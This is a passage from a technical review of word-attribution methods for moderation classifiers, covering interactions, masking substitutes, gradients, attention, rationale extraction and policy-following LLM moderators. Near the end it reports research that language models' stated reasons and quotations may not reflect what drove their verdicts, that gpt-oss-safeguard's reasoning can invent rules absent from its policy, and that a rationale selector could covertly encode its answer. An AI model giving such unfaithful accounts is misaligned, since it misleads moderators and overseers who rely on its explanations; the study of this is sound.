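For "pathetic" and "disgusting" the interaction is −0.74, because the second insult adds almost nothing to the first. For "animal" and "you" it is +0.74, because neither word raises the score much alone. For "not" and "idiot" it is −0.70. A negative interaction can mean that one insult repeats another or that "not" cancels an insult, so a reader also needs the effect of each word by itself. "Idiot" alone raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, "not" alone doesn't change it, and the interaction between them lowers it by 0.70 to 0.20.

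Larger combinations can matter as well. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report a test with a changed version of the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In the changed version, the trolley is already heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, still answered wrongly about 92% of the time. Shapley values, which give each word a single score, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing these with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. An analysis of combinations pointed to both occurrences of "trolley" acting together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost stopped making the mistake.

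### Finding the combinations in a long text

Until recently, programs could score combinations only in inputs with about 20 parts, because they examined every combination up to a certain size. A text of 100 words has more than 75 million sets of five. SPEX, the method that found the four words in the trolley problem, avoids examining them all by assuming that very few combinations matter and that those are small.

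The assumption seems to hold quite well. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, Kang and colleagues could predict much of how the score changed under random masking using about 114 terms on average, which is fewer than the number of words in the reviews. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's output on masked texts with little error.

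SPEX uses a mathematical tool called a Fourier transform, which writes the score of any masked version as a sum with one term for each possible set of words. A term counts as positive if an even number of its words remain in the text and as negative if an odd number do. For the two insults there are four terms:

- 0.705 for the empty set
- −0.215 for "pathetic"
- −0.205 for "disgusting"
- −0.185 for the pair.

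With both words present, the two single-word terms change sign, and the sum is 0.705 + 0.215 + 0.205 − 0.185 = 0.94. Multiplying the pair's term, −0.185, by four gives the interaction of −0.74.

In a long text, nearly all the terms are close to zero, and SPEX has to find the few that are not. It chooses its masks so that the terms fall into groups and the program can measure the sum of each group. If a group contains only one large term, the way that term's sign changes from one batch of masks to the next shows which words the term involves. The small terms in the group add noise to this pattern, so SPEX reads it with an error-correcting code, the technique used to recover digital messages from noisy signals. If a score depends on a great many combinations of words, several large terms fall into the same group and the method can fail.

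Testing words in combination takes many runs of the classifier. At the most thorough of three settings, Kang and colleagues list 27,648 runs for a text of 37 to 92 words and 31,488 for one of 93 to 215 words. The setting with the fewest runs needs 1,728 and 1,968 for the same length ranges. For comments of up to 14 words, testing every possible combination of masked words would take fewer runs than the most thorough setting.

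Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten while predicting scores equally well. They had noticed that when three words matter together, the pairs among them usually matter too. In their samples, when they dropped one word from a strong combination, the smaller combination was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Decision trees, which split cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, are good at learning this kind of pattern. ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains a series of small trees to predict the resulting scores, and extracts the combinations from the trees. Training the trees also takes time, so the total time falls by less than the number of runs, about threefold for film reviews. ProxySPEX does worse if a combination matters but its smaller parts do not.

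Butler, Agarwal and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n × log₂(n) runs for an input of n parts, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 words.

Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, also learns from trees but calculates the interactions from them much faster. It can then estimate and correct the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets it came closer to the true interactions than ProxySPEX, though many of those datasets were tables, not texts. The correction helps mainly when there are fewer than 30 parts or a very large number of runs. In a test on pictures with captions, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the results. For a comment of 100 words, a designer would probably do best to leave the correction out.

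Combinations are still hard to read. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues needed about 200 terms to describe a film review well, and they concede that interactions are harder to take in than scores for single words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a related doubt about SPEX. One of its tests compares combinations with plain lists of words that people had marked as relevant, so a good match doesn't establish that people think in such combinations. Coloured words on a screen also can't easily show that two of them cancel out, and although a designer could draw a line between the two, 200 lines would be useless.

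### What a reviewer gets for the money

The next table compares the methods on a 40-word comment that contains the two insults. The times include only the classifier runs, using the 40 milliseconds per run that Delaunay measured.

| Method | What the reviewer learns | Result for the two insults | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | what each word adds when all the others are present | 0.06 and 0.04 | 41 | 2 seconds |
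| Minimal removal set | which words together keep the flag in place | both words, as a set | about 80 | 3 seconds |
| LIME | roughly what each word adds across similar texts | 0.43 and 0.41, or less with closeness weights | about 1,000 | 40 seconds |
| Shapley values, 100 shuffles | each word's share of the score | about 0.43 and 0.41 | about 3,900 | 2.6 minutes |
| ProxySPEX | which words strengthen, repeat or cancel each other | −0.74 for the pair | about 430 to 1,700 | 17 to 68 seconds |
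| SPEX | the same | −0.74 for the pair | 1,728 to 27,648 | 1 to 18 minutes |

The count of 80 runs holds only if the search goes straight to the two insults. A set of five words would take at least 191 runs. With a chatbot-style model that needs 4.4 seconds per run, 80 runs would take about six minutes and LIME well over an hour, unless the platform spread the work over many machines.

Finding combinations no longer has to take more computation than LIME, so the main obstacle to using them is how to display them. For a reviewer who has to confirm or overrule a flag, the minimal removal set looks like the best choice, since it answers that reviewer's question and fits on an ordinary screen. A platform could search for one only when leave-one-out finds no single word with a large effect. If a comment scores 0.94 and removing any one word lowers the score by at most 0.06, the evidence is probably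 spread over several words, and the program can then look for the set.

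## What should stand in the place of a removed word?

An attribution score is calculated by comparing a text with an altered version of it, so the score depends on the alteration as well as on the word. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, point out that the term f(x without i) in the leave-one-out formula has no exact definition. A text with a missing word is an incomplete input, so someone has to decide what the classifier receives instead.

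### Five versions of one sentence

A program can take "plague" out of "You people are a plague on this town" in five common ways:

- It can delete the word and close the gap. Every later word then moves up one place, and language models are sensitive to position.
- It can insert a MASK token, a placeholder that some language models learn in their first training, when they practise guessing hidden words.
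- It can use a zero vector. A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the program sets all the numbers for "plague" to zero.
- It can block attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. "Plague" keeps its place, but no other token can draw on it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this option because it leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged.
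- It can ask a language model which words would fit the gap, score the sentence with each of them, and average the scores, giving likelier words more weight.

With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Option | Score of the altered sentence | Attribution score of "plague" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| MASK token | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Zero vector | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Blocked attention | 0.39 | 0.47 |
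| Average over likely words | 0.63 | 0.23 |

For the last row, suppose the language model gives "burden" a probability of 0.5, "curse" 0.3 and "blessing" 0.2, and the classifier scores the three resulting sentences 0.72, 0.88 and 0.05. The weighted average is 0.63. "Plague" gets a low attribution score because most of its likely replacements are nearly as hostile.

Deleting a word measures how the classifier scores the sentence without it, while averaging over possible replacements measures how much the word matters compared with others a writer might have used there.

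### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting "plague" from "You people are a plague on this town" leaves "You people are a on this town", which is unlike the whole comments the classifier learned from. The score may therefore change for reasons that have little to do with "plague". Harbecke and Alt imagine a film-review classifier that treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and pushes the score towards negative, so almost every word looks important. In a negative review, the same deletions change nothing, so no word looks important. A toxicity classifier that associated broken grammar with abuse would similarly make insults look unimportant, because deleting an insult would remove one sign of toxicity and add another.

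In Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a score of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills empty space, lowered the score to 0.890. The comma therefore gets an attribution score of 0.089, although it is hard to see how it conveys anything about the film.

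A score can also stay high when it should fall. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stays the same. In one example, a model had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about the inventor. It answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did".

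Feng and colleagues did this for questions about passages, questions about pictures, and pairs of sentences where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other. The shortened texts averaged about two words. People answered 76% of the picture questions correctly when they saw the full question, but only 41% when they saw the shortened one. When crowd workers chose between a shortened text and one with the same number of words removed at random, they split almost evenly in most tasks.

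The attribution scores also changed as the program removed words. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program removed a single word that seemed not to matter. LIME and Shapley values also rely on heavily altered texts, since many of their masked versions lack half the words or more, while leave-one-out removes only one word at a time.

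Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models, which are overconfident on nonsensical input. In one example, the passage described where two American football teams practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The model treated "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. A highlight that skipped "Broncos" would be faithful to the model but implausible to a human reader.

### Why random starting values matter

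Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a program replaces a word and one particular trained classifier's score changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. They are therefore not convinced by the common complaint that no one can tell whether the score for such an input fell because the word mattered or because the text looked odd.

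Their own objection is that readers assume a highlight reflects what the classifier learned from its training data, but a classifier can't learn from that data how to score a kind of text the data doesn't contain. Its score for such text depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers with which training began and the settings the designer chose.

Their example is a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word in the input leaves a lone MASK token, which never appeared in training. Suppose "pleasant" scores 0.70 for "positive" and the lone MASK token happens to score 0.10. The attribution score of "pleasant" is the difference, 0.60. If retraining with different random numbers leaves "pleasant" at 0.70 but gives the MASK token 0.90, the attribution score becomes −0.20, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.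 Each attribution score is correct for its own classifier, but a moderator who saw "pleasant" marked as evidence against a positive label would draw the wrong conclusion about what the second classifier had learned.

### Which option disturbs a classifier least?

Hase and colleagues compared the five options on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models first trained to predict hidden words. They trained each model ten times, with different random seeds, on two tasks. In SNLI, the model classifies how two sentences relate to each other, and in SST-2, it classifies a film-review sentence as positive or negative. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. A smaller fall suggests that the altered texts were closer to those the classifier was trained on.

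The two best options were blocking attention to the removed word and replacing it with a MASK token. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than MASK tokens for BERT, and deleting the word was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Averaging over likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

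The good result for MASK tokens is a little surprising. Kim and colleagues left them out of their comparison because the token never appears when a classifier trains on its task. But BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text containing MASK tokens, and they evidently retained some of what they learned from it. A model trained without MASK tokens would not have this advantage.

The poor result for averaging is weaker evidence against it than it seems. For the other four options, Hase and colleagues removed ten random selections of words from each text and took the majority answer. Averaging was so slow that they used only one selection, so no majority vote could correct its errors. When 80% of a review is missing, a language model also has little context for filling the gaps and may well turn praise into criticism. The new sentence would resemble normal text, and the classifier could label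 it correctly but still be counted as wrong.

### The case for likely words

Kim and colleagues call their version of averaging input marginalisation. It replaces the score of the text without word i by

Σ p(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place of word i)

The sum runs over the possible substitutes w, and p is the probability BERT gives each one. The attribution score is the difference in log-odds between the original score and this average. In the sentence about great fun, BERT gave a probability of 0.009 to "a" and 0.002 to "not" in place of the comma. Inserting "not" cut the score to 0.457, but "not" is so unlikely there that it barely affects the average.

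BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Kim and colleagues skipped tokens with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 per word on average and hardly changed the results. A 40-word comment would still need about 31,600 runs of the classifier, or 21 minutes at 40 milliseconds each. Ten substitutes per word would need about 400 runs and 16 seconds, plus the time BERT takes to propose them.

Kim and colleagues' method produced more plausible highlights than the older method, which put a padding token in the gap. Words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for the older method. In sentences correctly classified as positive, 72% of the words that people had labelled positive were among the ten with the highest scores, up from 64%. Kim and colleagues also tested faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked words and checking how quickly the classifier's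 score fell, and their method did best.

Harbecke and Alt developed nearly the same method and compared it with deletion. The two sets of attribution scores had a correlation of 0.60 on sentence pairs, 0.52 on film reviews and only 0.25 on a grammatical correctness task (1 would mean perfect agreement). The choice of substitute therefore changes the highlight a good deal, although a low correlation doesn't show which version is better.

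One of their examples also shows a weakness of the approach. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only substitution made "forced" look important. Replacing it with "beautiful" or "wonderful" changed the classifier's answer to positive, even though "thoroughly condescending" remained. The change in score reflects both the removal of "forced" and the addition of strong praise.

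### The reply in *Double Trouble*

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' results but disputed their interpretation. The faithfulness test had replaced the top-ranked words with words from BERT, and input marginalisation uses the same kind of replacement to rank them. Pham and colleagues added a comparison with plain deletion, which Kim and colleagues had not included. They then ran the test on SST-2 in two ways, deleting the top-ranked words or replacing them with words from BERT. The numbers below summarise the classifier's remaining confidence as the top-ranked words are deleted or replaced, so lower is better.

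| How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces them with BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. On four other measures that avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deletion. Input marginalisation also matched people's judgements less well. On long passages where people had marked the important sentences, its agreement with their marks was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for deletion.

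Their most serious objection concerns predictable words. When BERT sees "hot air balloons" with "hot" hidden, it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The program then replaces the word almost entirely with itself. If BERT gives the original word a probability q, the fall in the classifier score is

(1 − q) × (original score − average score with the other substitutes)

When q is 0.9997, "hot" keeps only 0.03% of its effect. Its score stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomly reset the classifier's last layer. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the exact missing word 49% to 65% of the time across their three datasets.

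Abuse often comes in stock phrases such as "go back to your own country", where a language model can easily guess "country". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.95, and the classifier scores the original comment 0.90 and versions with other substitutes 0.10 on average, "country" gets an attribution score of only 0.04. Harbecke and Alt might call this correct, because they define relevance as the information a word adds to its context, and a predictable word adds little. But a moderator may instead want to know which words triggered the flag.

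Pham and colleagues also doubt that leave-one-out needs much fixing. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, whereas deleting about half the words, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. This is reassuring, but accuracy misses changes in the classifier's score that don't change its answer. In Kim and colleagues' example, removing the comma lowered the score by 0.089 without changing the answer, which would be enough to highlight the comma on some screens.

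When BERT filled the gaps with likely words, LIME's highlights did slightly but consistently better on tests that retrain the classifier without the highlighted words, though they did not match people's marks any better. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) also supports using realistic text, in this case for models that write one word after another. In its tests, several programs that rewrite whole texts gave consistent results, while simpler token replacements did not.

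### Training a classifier on texts with gaps

Another solution is to train the classifier on texts with gaps. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the same label. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between deletion, MASK tokens, zero vectors and blocked attention almost disappeared. They didn't train with averaged substitutes because it would have taken too long. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average and by 1.5 points at most.

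*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) avoided even this loss by leaving half of each batch intact and masking the other half at a random rate between 0% and 100%. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa trained this way performed as well on intact texts as after ordinary training, although it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) recommends random masking solely to make classifiers more accurate.

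Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had learned to treat masked texts as normal input. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a classifier should do at least as well on it as it would by always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary training, but not after masked training. In a statistical test of the network's internal activity, masked texts consistently passed as normal input only after masked training, with a few exceptions when every token was masked.

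In 2018, Feng and colleagues had trained their models to be unsure about reduced texts, whereas Hase and colleagues trained theirs to keep the original label. Feng and colleagues' training barely changed accuracy, and the shortest question about a passage that still produced the original answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average. That is an improvement, but many of the reduced questions must still have been very short.

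Masked training does not fully solve the problem of predictable words. A classifier trained on texts with gaps and their original labels learns the probability of a label given the remaining words, which input marginalisation estimates by averaging. If the classifier learns this probability well, hiding "country" in a stock phrase may again have little effect on its prediction.

In moderation, training on many masked copies could also strengthen the link a classifier makes between a group's name and toxicity. For example, if the training data contain "Muslims are a plague on this town", labelled toxic, a masked copy might keep only "Muslims" and "town" but still have the toxic label. None of Hase and colleagues' six datasets concerns abuse, so a platform would have to test for this itself, using harmless posts that mention minority groups.

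In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that learns from the first stage of training to restore masked tokens, with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens masked. They count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input, and if training has prepared the model for that kind of change. Ordinary methods of removing words fail the second condition. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It is a general language model, so a platform would still have to turn it into a moderation classifier.

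### Correcting the scores of a finished classifier

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, offer a cheaper repair that leaves the classifier as it is. They noticed that masking often pushes a model towards one particular class. A model that reads brain scans, for instance, may answer "healthy" when someone blacks out irrelevant areas, even though the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, takes the raw scores z that the model gives to each class and replaces them with

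Wz + b

A program chooses W and b to make the corrected answers on masked inputs match the model's answers on the intact inputs as closely as possible. Because the distortion grows with the share of missing words, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

They tested the method on medical data, including exam questions that they gave to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. It often reduced the skew more than retraining, deleting tokens or blocking attention did, although retraining reduced it more on brain scans. They report better explanations only for the scans. For text, they showed that the model predicted the classes in more normal proportions, which is a weaker result.

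The correction can do little for leave-one-out on a classifier with a single toxicity score, because it only multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Both numbers are the same for every version of the comment with one word masked, so the ranking of the words doesn't change unless the multiplier is negative, which would be a sign that something had gone wrong. The correction can still change how many words pass a fixed cut-off, and it could matter more for LIME, which compares texts with different numbers of gaps.

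### What to choose

A builder who can retrain the classifier should train it on masked copies and leave half of each batch intact, as Madsen and colleagues did. MASK tokens are then the obvious substitute, provided the program uses them the same way in training and explanation. The platform must also use the retrained classifier for its decisions. Otherwise the highlights will explain a classifier that did not flag the post.

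A builder who can't retrain the model but can run it on their own machines should block attention to the removed word, or replace the word with a MASK token if the model learned MASK tokens in pretraining. The evidence comes mainly from BERT and RoBERTa, so it is weaker for newer models.

If the builder can only send texts to someone else's model and receive scores, plain deletion is good enough for leave-one-out. For LIME and other methods that remove many words at once, it is worth filling the gaps with likely words, or applying Sridhar and colleagues' correction if the provider supplies the scores it needs. With a chatbot-style model, Madsen and colleagues suggest telling the model in the prompt that some text may be redacted and how the gaps are marked, but they did not test this.

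Two easy checks make sense in every case. The first is to score a fully masked text. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) found that a classifier that averaged information from all its tokens did not give a neutral result for such a text until the mask was applied again just before the averaging. If a fully masked comment scores 0.70 for "toxic", the masking may have a similar fault. The second check is to compute the highlights for a few hundred posts with two different substitutes. Words that stand out with both are safer to show to a moderator than words that stand out with only one.

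## How else can the words be found, and what changes with large language models?

Masking needs only the classifier's scores. Someone who has the classifier can also find the words from its internal calculations, which may take one or two runs of the classifier instead of the dozens that masking takes.

### Estimating the fall from gradients

A classifier's score depends on the numbers in its tokens' vectors. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token:

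a_i = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of token i. The result estimates how far the score would fall if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the score kept falling at its current rate. A program gets all the gradients from one forward and one backward run through the network, whether the post has four words or 400.

The assumption often fails. Suppose a single number x, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of "plague", and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8x)). The score is 0.98 with the word and 0.02 without it, a difference of 0.96. But the curve is almost flat near the top, so gradient times input gives the word only 0.14. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a gradient can be zero even though a larger change to the input would change the output. Using log-odds instead of the score fixes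 this example, because log-odds rise in a straight line as x increases. It doesn't help when the flat stretch lies deeper in the network, or when either of two insults, such as "pathetic" and "disgusting", is enough to keep the score high without the other.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds up the gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline b, an input that is supposed to contain no information, and ends at the real text:

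a_i = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢⱼ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, all the words fade in together. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at, say, 50 values of t, which takes 50 forward and 50 backward runs of the model. For the curve above, the method gives "plague" its full 0.96. The attribution scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), so two redundant insults share the credit, much as they do with Shapley values.

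The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the baseline, which is commonly made of zero vectors, padding tokens or MASK tokens. If a comment scores 0.94 and the baseline scores 0.10, the method divides 0.84 among the words, but if the baseline scores 0.40, it divides only 0.54. The points along the path are also strange inputs, since a point halfway between "plague" and a MASK token isn't a word. Pramanik and colleagues add that the method can understate a word's influence where the score changes abruptly.

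### Do attention weights explain anything?

In the attention step, each token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it draws on. The model already computes these weights, and they are easy to display as highlights.

Two papers from 2019 disagree about what such a highlight means, as summarised in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026). Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it. Their reply has some force, because a classifier that could have reached its score with other weights still reached it with these.

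However, attention weights don't measure whether the marked words changed the score, which is what matters for a moderator's highlight. A token can receive a large weight and contribute little, because the model multiplies the weight by a vector that may be close to zero. Information also travels between layers by routes that bypass attention. A large model has many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Attention can suggest which words to mask first, but it's still necessary to mask them to see whether the score changes.

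### Classifiers that choose their words first

Another approach is to build the highlight into the classifier. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes the standard design, from 2016, which has two networks. The first selects some words from the text, and the second classifies the text from those words alone, so the highlight shows exactly what the second network received. The two are trained together so that the first learns to select words that lead to correct classifications.

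A selector rewarded for choosing few words may stop after one insult, since one is enough for the classifier to get the right answer. Carton, Mei and Resnick addressed this in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), a paper about personal attacks in online comments. They added an adversary, another network trained to detect the attack from the words the selector left behind. The selector is penalized when the adversary succeeds, so it learns to pick "disgusting" as well as "pathetic". They also manually set the classifier to output "no attack" when the selector picks nothing, a sensible default for comments.

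The platform has to replace its existing classifier to use this design. Because the selector processes the whole comment, it could also learn to encode its own classification in what it selects, for example by selecting a full stop whenever a comment is toxic. The highlight would then accurately show what the second network received, but not why the comment was toxic. Readers would notice a highlighted full stop, but they might miss a subtler code.

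### Moderation models that follow a written policy

The classifiers described so far learned their rules from labelled examples. A large language model can instead receive the rules as text. The platform puts its policy and a post into one prompt and asks whether the post breaks the policy. An employee can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

Some of these models write out their reasoning first. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. In the company's own test, models judged each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much more general model, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The figures look low because the test is strict. A model that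 was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would score about 48% if its errors were independent.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its reasoning models, and that reasoning is too slow and expensive to use on every post on a large platform. In its own products, a small classifier selects the texts that need a closer look. Even so, the company used up to 16% of all its computing power for safety reasoning in some recent launches.

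Other models generate no text. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B, made by the company Musubi, in October 2026 on behalf of ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools. The model takes a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in a single run. Ponak and colleagues call this type a decision model and consider it fast enough for live chat. It needs less than 50 milliseconds per message, according to Сизов (2026), in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*. Later that month, Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced a similar model that also answers many policy questions in one run and that platforms can host themselves. CoPE-B-S1 belongs to the same family as the nine-billion-parameter model in *CoPE* (2025), which matched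 or beat the accuracy of leading models in seven areas of harm at about 1% of their size.

### Masking the post but not the policy

Masking works on a policy-following model once the program has a score. Some models return one directly. With others, the program can compute it from the model's raw preferences for the answers "Yes" and "No", called logits. Google's ShieldGemma works in this way, according to the documentation page *ShieldGemma*. If y and n are the two logits, the score for "violates" is

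e^y / (e^y + e^n)

and its log-odds are simply y − n. Suppose that "You people are a plague on this town" gives "Yes" a logit 1.8 higher than "No". The score is then 0.86. If "No" leads by 0.8 once the program masks "plague", the score falls to 0.31, and the word gets an attribution score of 0.55, or 2.6 in log-odds.

The program must mask words only in the post. A policy might forbid "comparing people to vermin, disease or a plague". If the program removed every "plague" from the prompt, it would change the rule as well as the post, and the change in score could not be attributed to the post alone. Masking a clause of the policy can help show which rule the model applied, but that result should appear beside the policy text, not on the post.

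The choice of substitute also needs to be reconsidered. Asterisks or a row of underscores can look like a censored swear word, so a language model may give a post a higher abuse score because of the mask itself. A designer can test for this by masking harmless words in harmless posts and checking whether the score stays low.

A 100-word comment still takes 101 runs, or about five seconds at 50 milliseconds each. The computation in each run also depends on the length of the policy, which may be much longer than the post. With a policy of 1,000 tokens and another 150 for the post and the question, 101 runs would process about 116,000 tokens. But if the policy comes first in the prompt, the system can store its calculations for that part and reuse them, which cuts the total to about 16,000.

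Models that score several categories at once also save runs. With PolicyLM, a program can mask each word once and record how far each category's score falls, so the highlights for "threat" and "insult" come from the same 101 runs.

### When there is no usable probability

Shilpika and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a language model on their own machines can easily get its probabilities, unlike someone who uses it through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. If the model gives only a "yes" or "no", leave-one-out can find a word only if removing it reverses the answer. It would find "plague" in the example above. It would find nothing in "What a pathetic, disgusting answer", because the answer stays "yes" when either insult is removed alone.

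A minimal removal set is still possible in principle, since it is defined only by the decision. But the search uses the scores to choose which word to try first. Without them, it would have to try pairs of words with little to guide the order.

If the model's answers vary at random, the program could also ask the same question many times and count the answers. This is a poor substitute when the effects are small. With 100 answers for each version, the typical random error in the difference between 0.94 and 0.90 is about 0.04, as large as the difference itself.

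Asking the model to state its confidence uses fewer resources but is riskier. According to a model card on the hosting site FriendliAI, the confidence one moderation model stated was no better than a coin toss at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The card recommends using the probability of the decision token instead. This is a developer's report on a single model, but it is a reason for caution about methods such as *LAMP* (2025). That method alters the input, collects the probabilities the language model reports, and fits a linear formula to them, with the model's stated reasons as the variables.

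Reasoning creates a different difficulty. Once a model has written "this post compares a group of people to a disease, so it violates the policy", the probability of "violates" is close to 1 whatever it would have been without the reasoning. The relevant score is an average over everything the model might have written:

P(violates | post) = Σ P(r | post) × P(violates | post, r)

The sum runs over all possible chains of reasoning r, so no program can compute it exactly. The program has to let the model reason again for each masked version of the post, preferably several times, because the original reasoning still contains the evidence masked in the post. If each attempt took the 4.4 seconds that Delaunay measured for a chatbot-style model, 20 attempts per version of a 40-word comment would take about an hour when run one after another.

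Some models can run with reasoning turned off. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a policy-following model with a switch for this. Turning reasoning off would let the program mask words quickly, but the highlight would explain the verdict the model reaches without reasoning. If a platform made its decision with reasoning on, the highlight could mark the wrong words for that decision.

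Shilpika and colleagues take another route and measure how much a word in the prompt matters to the response as a whole. Their score is the logarithm of

P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt without the word)

The denominator is an average over possible substitutes for the word, as in input marginalisation. The method suits written answers, but it explains their exact wording rather than the verdict. If the answer quotes "plague", hiding that word in the post will make the answer much less likely, even if the model would have given the same verdict in other words.

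### Are the quoted words the real reasons?

It is much easier to ask the model which words in the post led to its verdict, then highlight the words it quotes. The answer is usually fluent and sensible, but the model generates it as more text rather than by measuring its own calculations.

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify texts and quote their evidence. The texts included 300 comments from Wikipedia discussions in which people had marked the personal attacks. GPT-4 returned at least one genuine quotation every time it should have, and Gemini failed to do so in 4.3% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's quotations agreed with the human marks at 0.85 for comments it classified correctly and 0.15 for those it got wrong. In the misclassified comments, it still quoted nearly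 everything that people had marked, but most of what it quoted was unmarked, as would be expected if most of its errors were false alarms.

Those results concern plausibility. Elbakian and Carton also removed the words that people had marked, and accuracy on the comments fell from 78% to 53% for GPT-4 and from 70% to 56% for Gemini. So both models depended heavily on those words, and GPT-4's quotations largely matched them when its verdict was right. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that GPT-4 quotes the words it relies on, because the experiment did not remove the quotations themselves.

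A quotation can influence a model's verdict only if the model writes the quotation first, and even then other words in the post may influence the verdict too. On the Wikipedia comments, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time when it gave the verdict first and 74% when it gave the quotation first.

Several recent papers question whether a language model's explanation shows what drove its decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a convincing reason does not identify the source of a decision, and notes that people can also give persuasive reasons for a choice they did not make, when someone has secretly swapped it for their own. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attribution scores to compare the words that drive a model's decision with those that drive its explanation. The two sets of words can differ even when the explanation looks consistent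 with the decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its own model, gpt-oss-safeguard, can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy it received.

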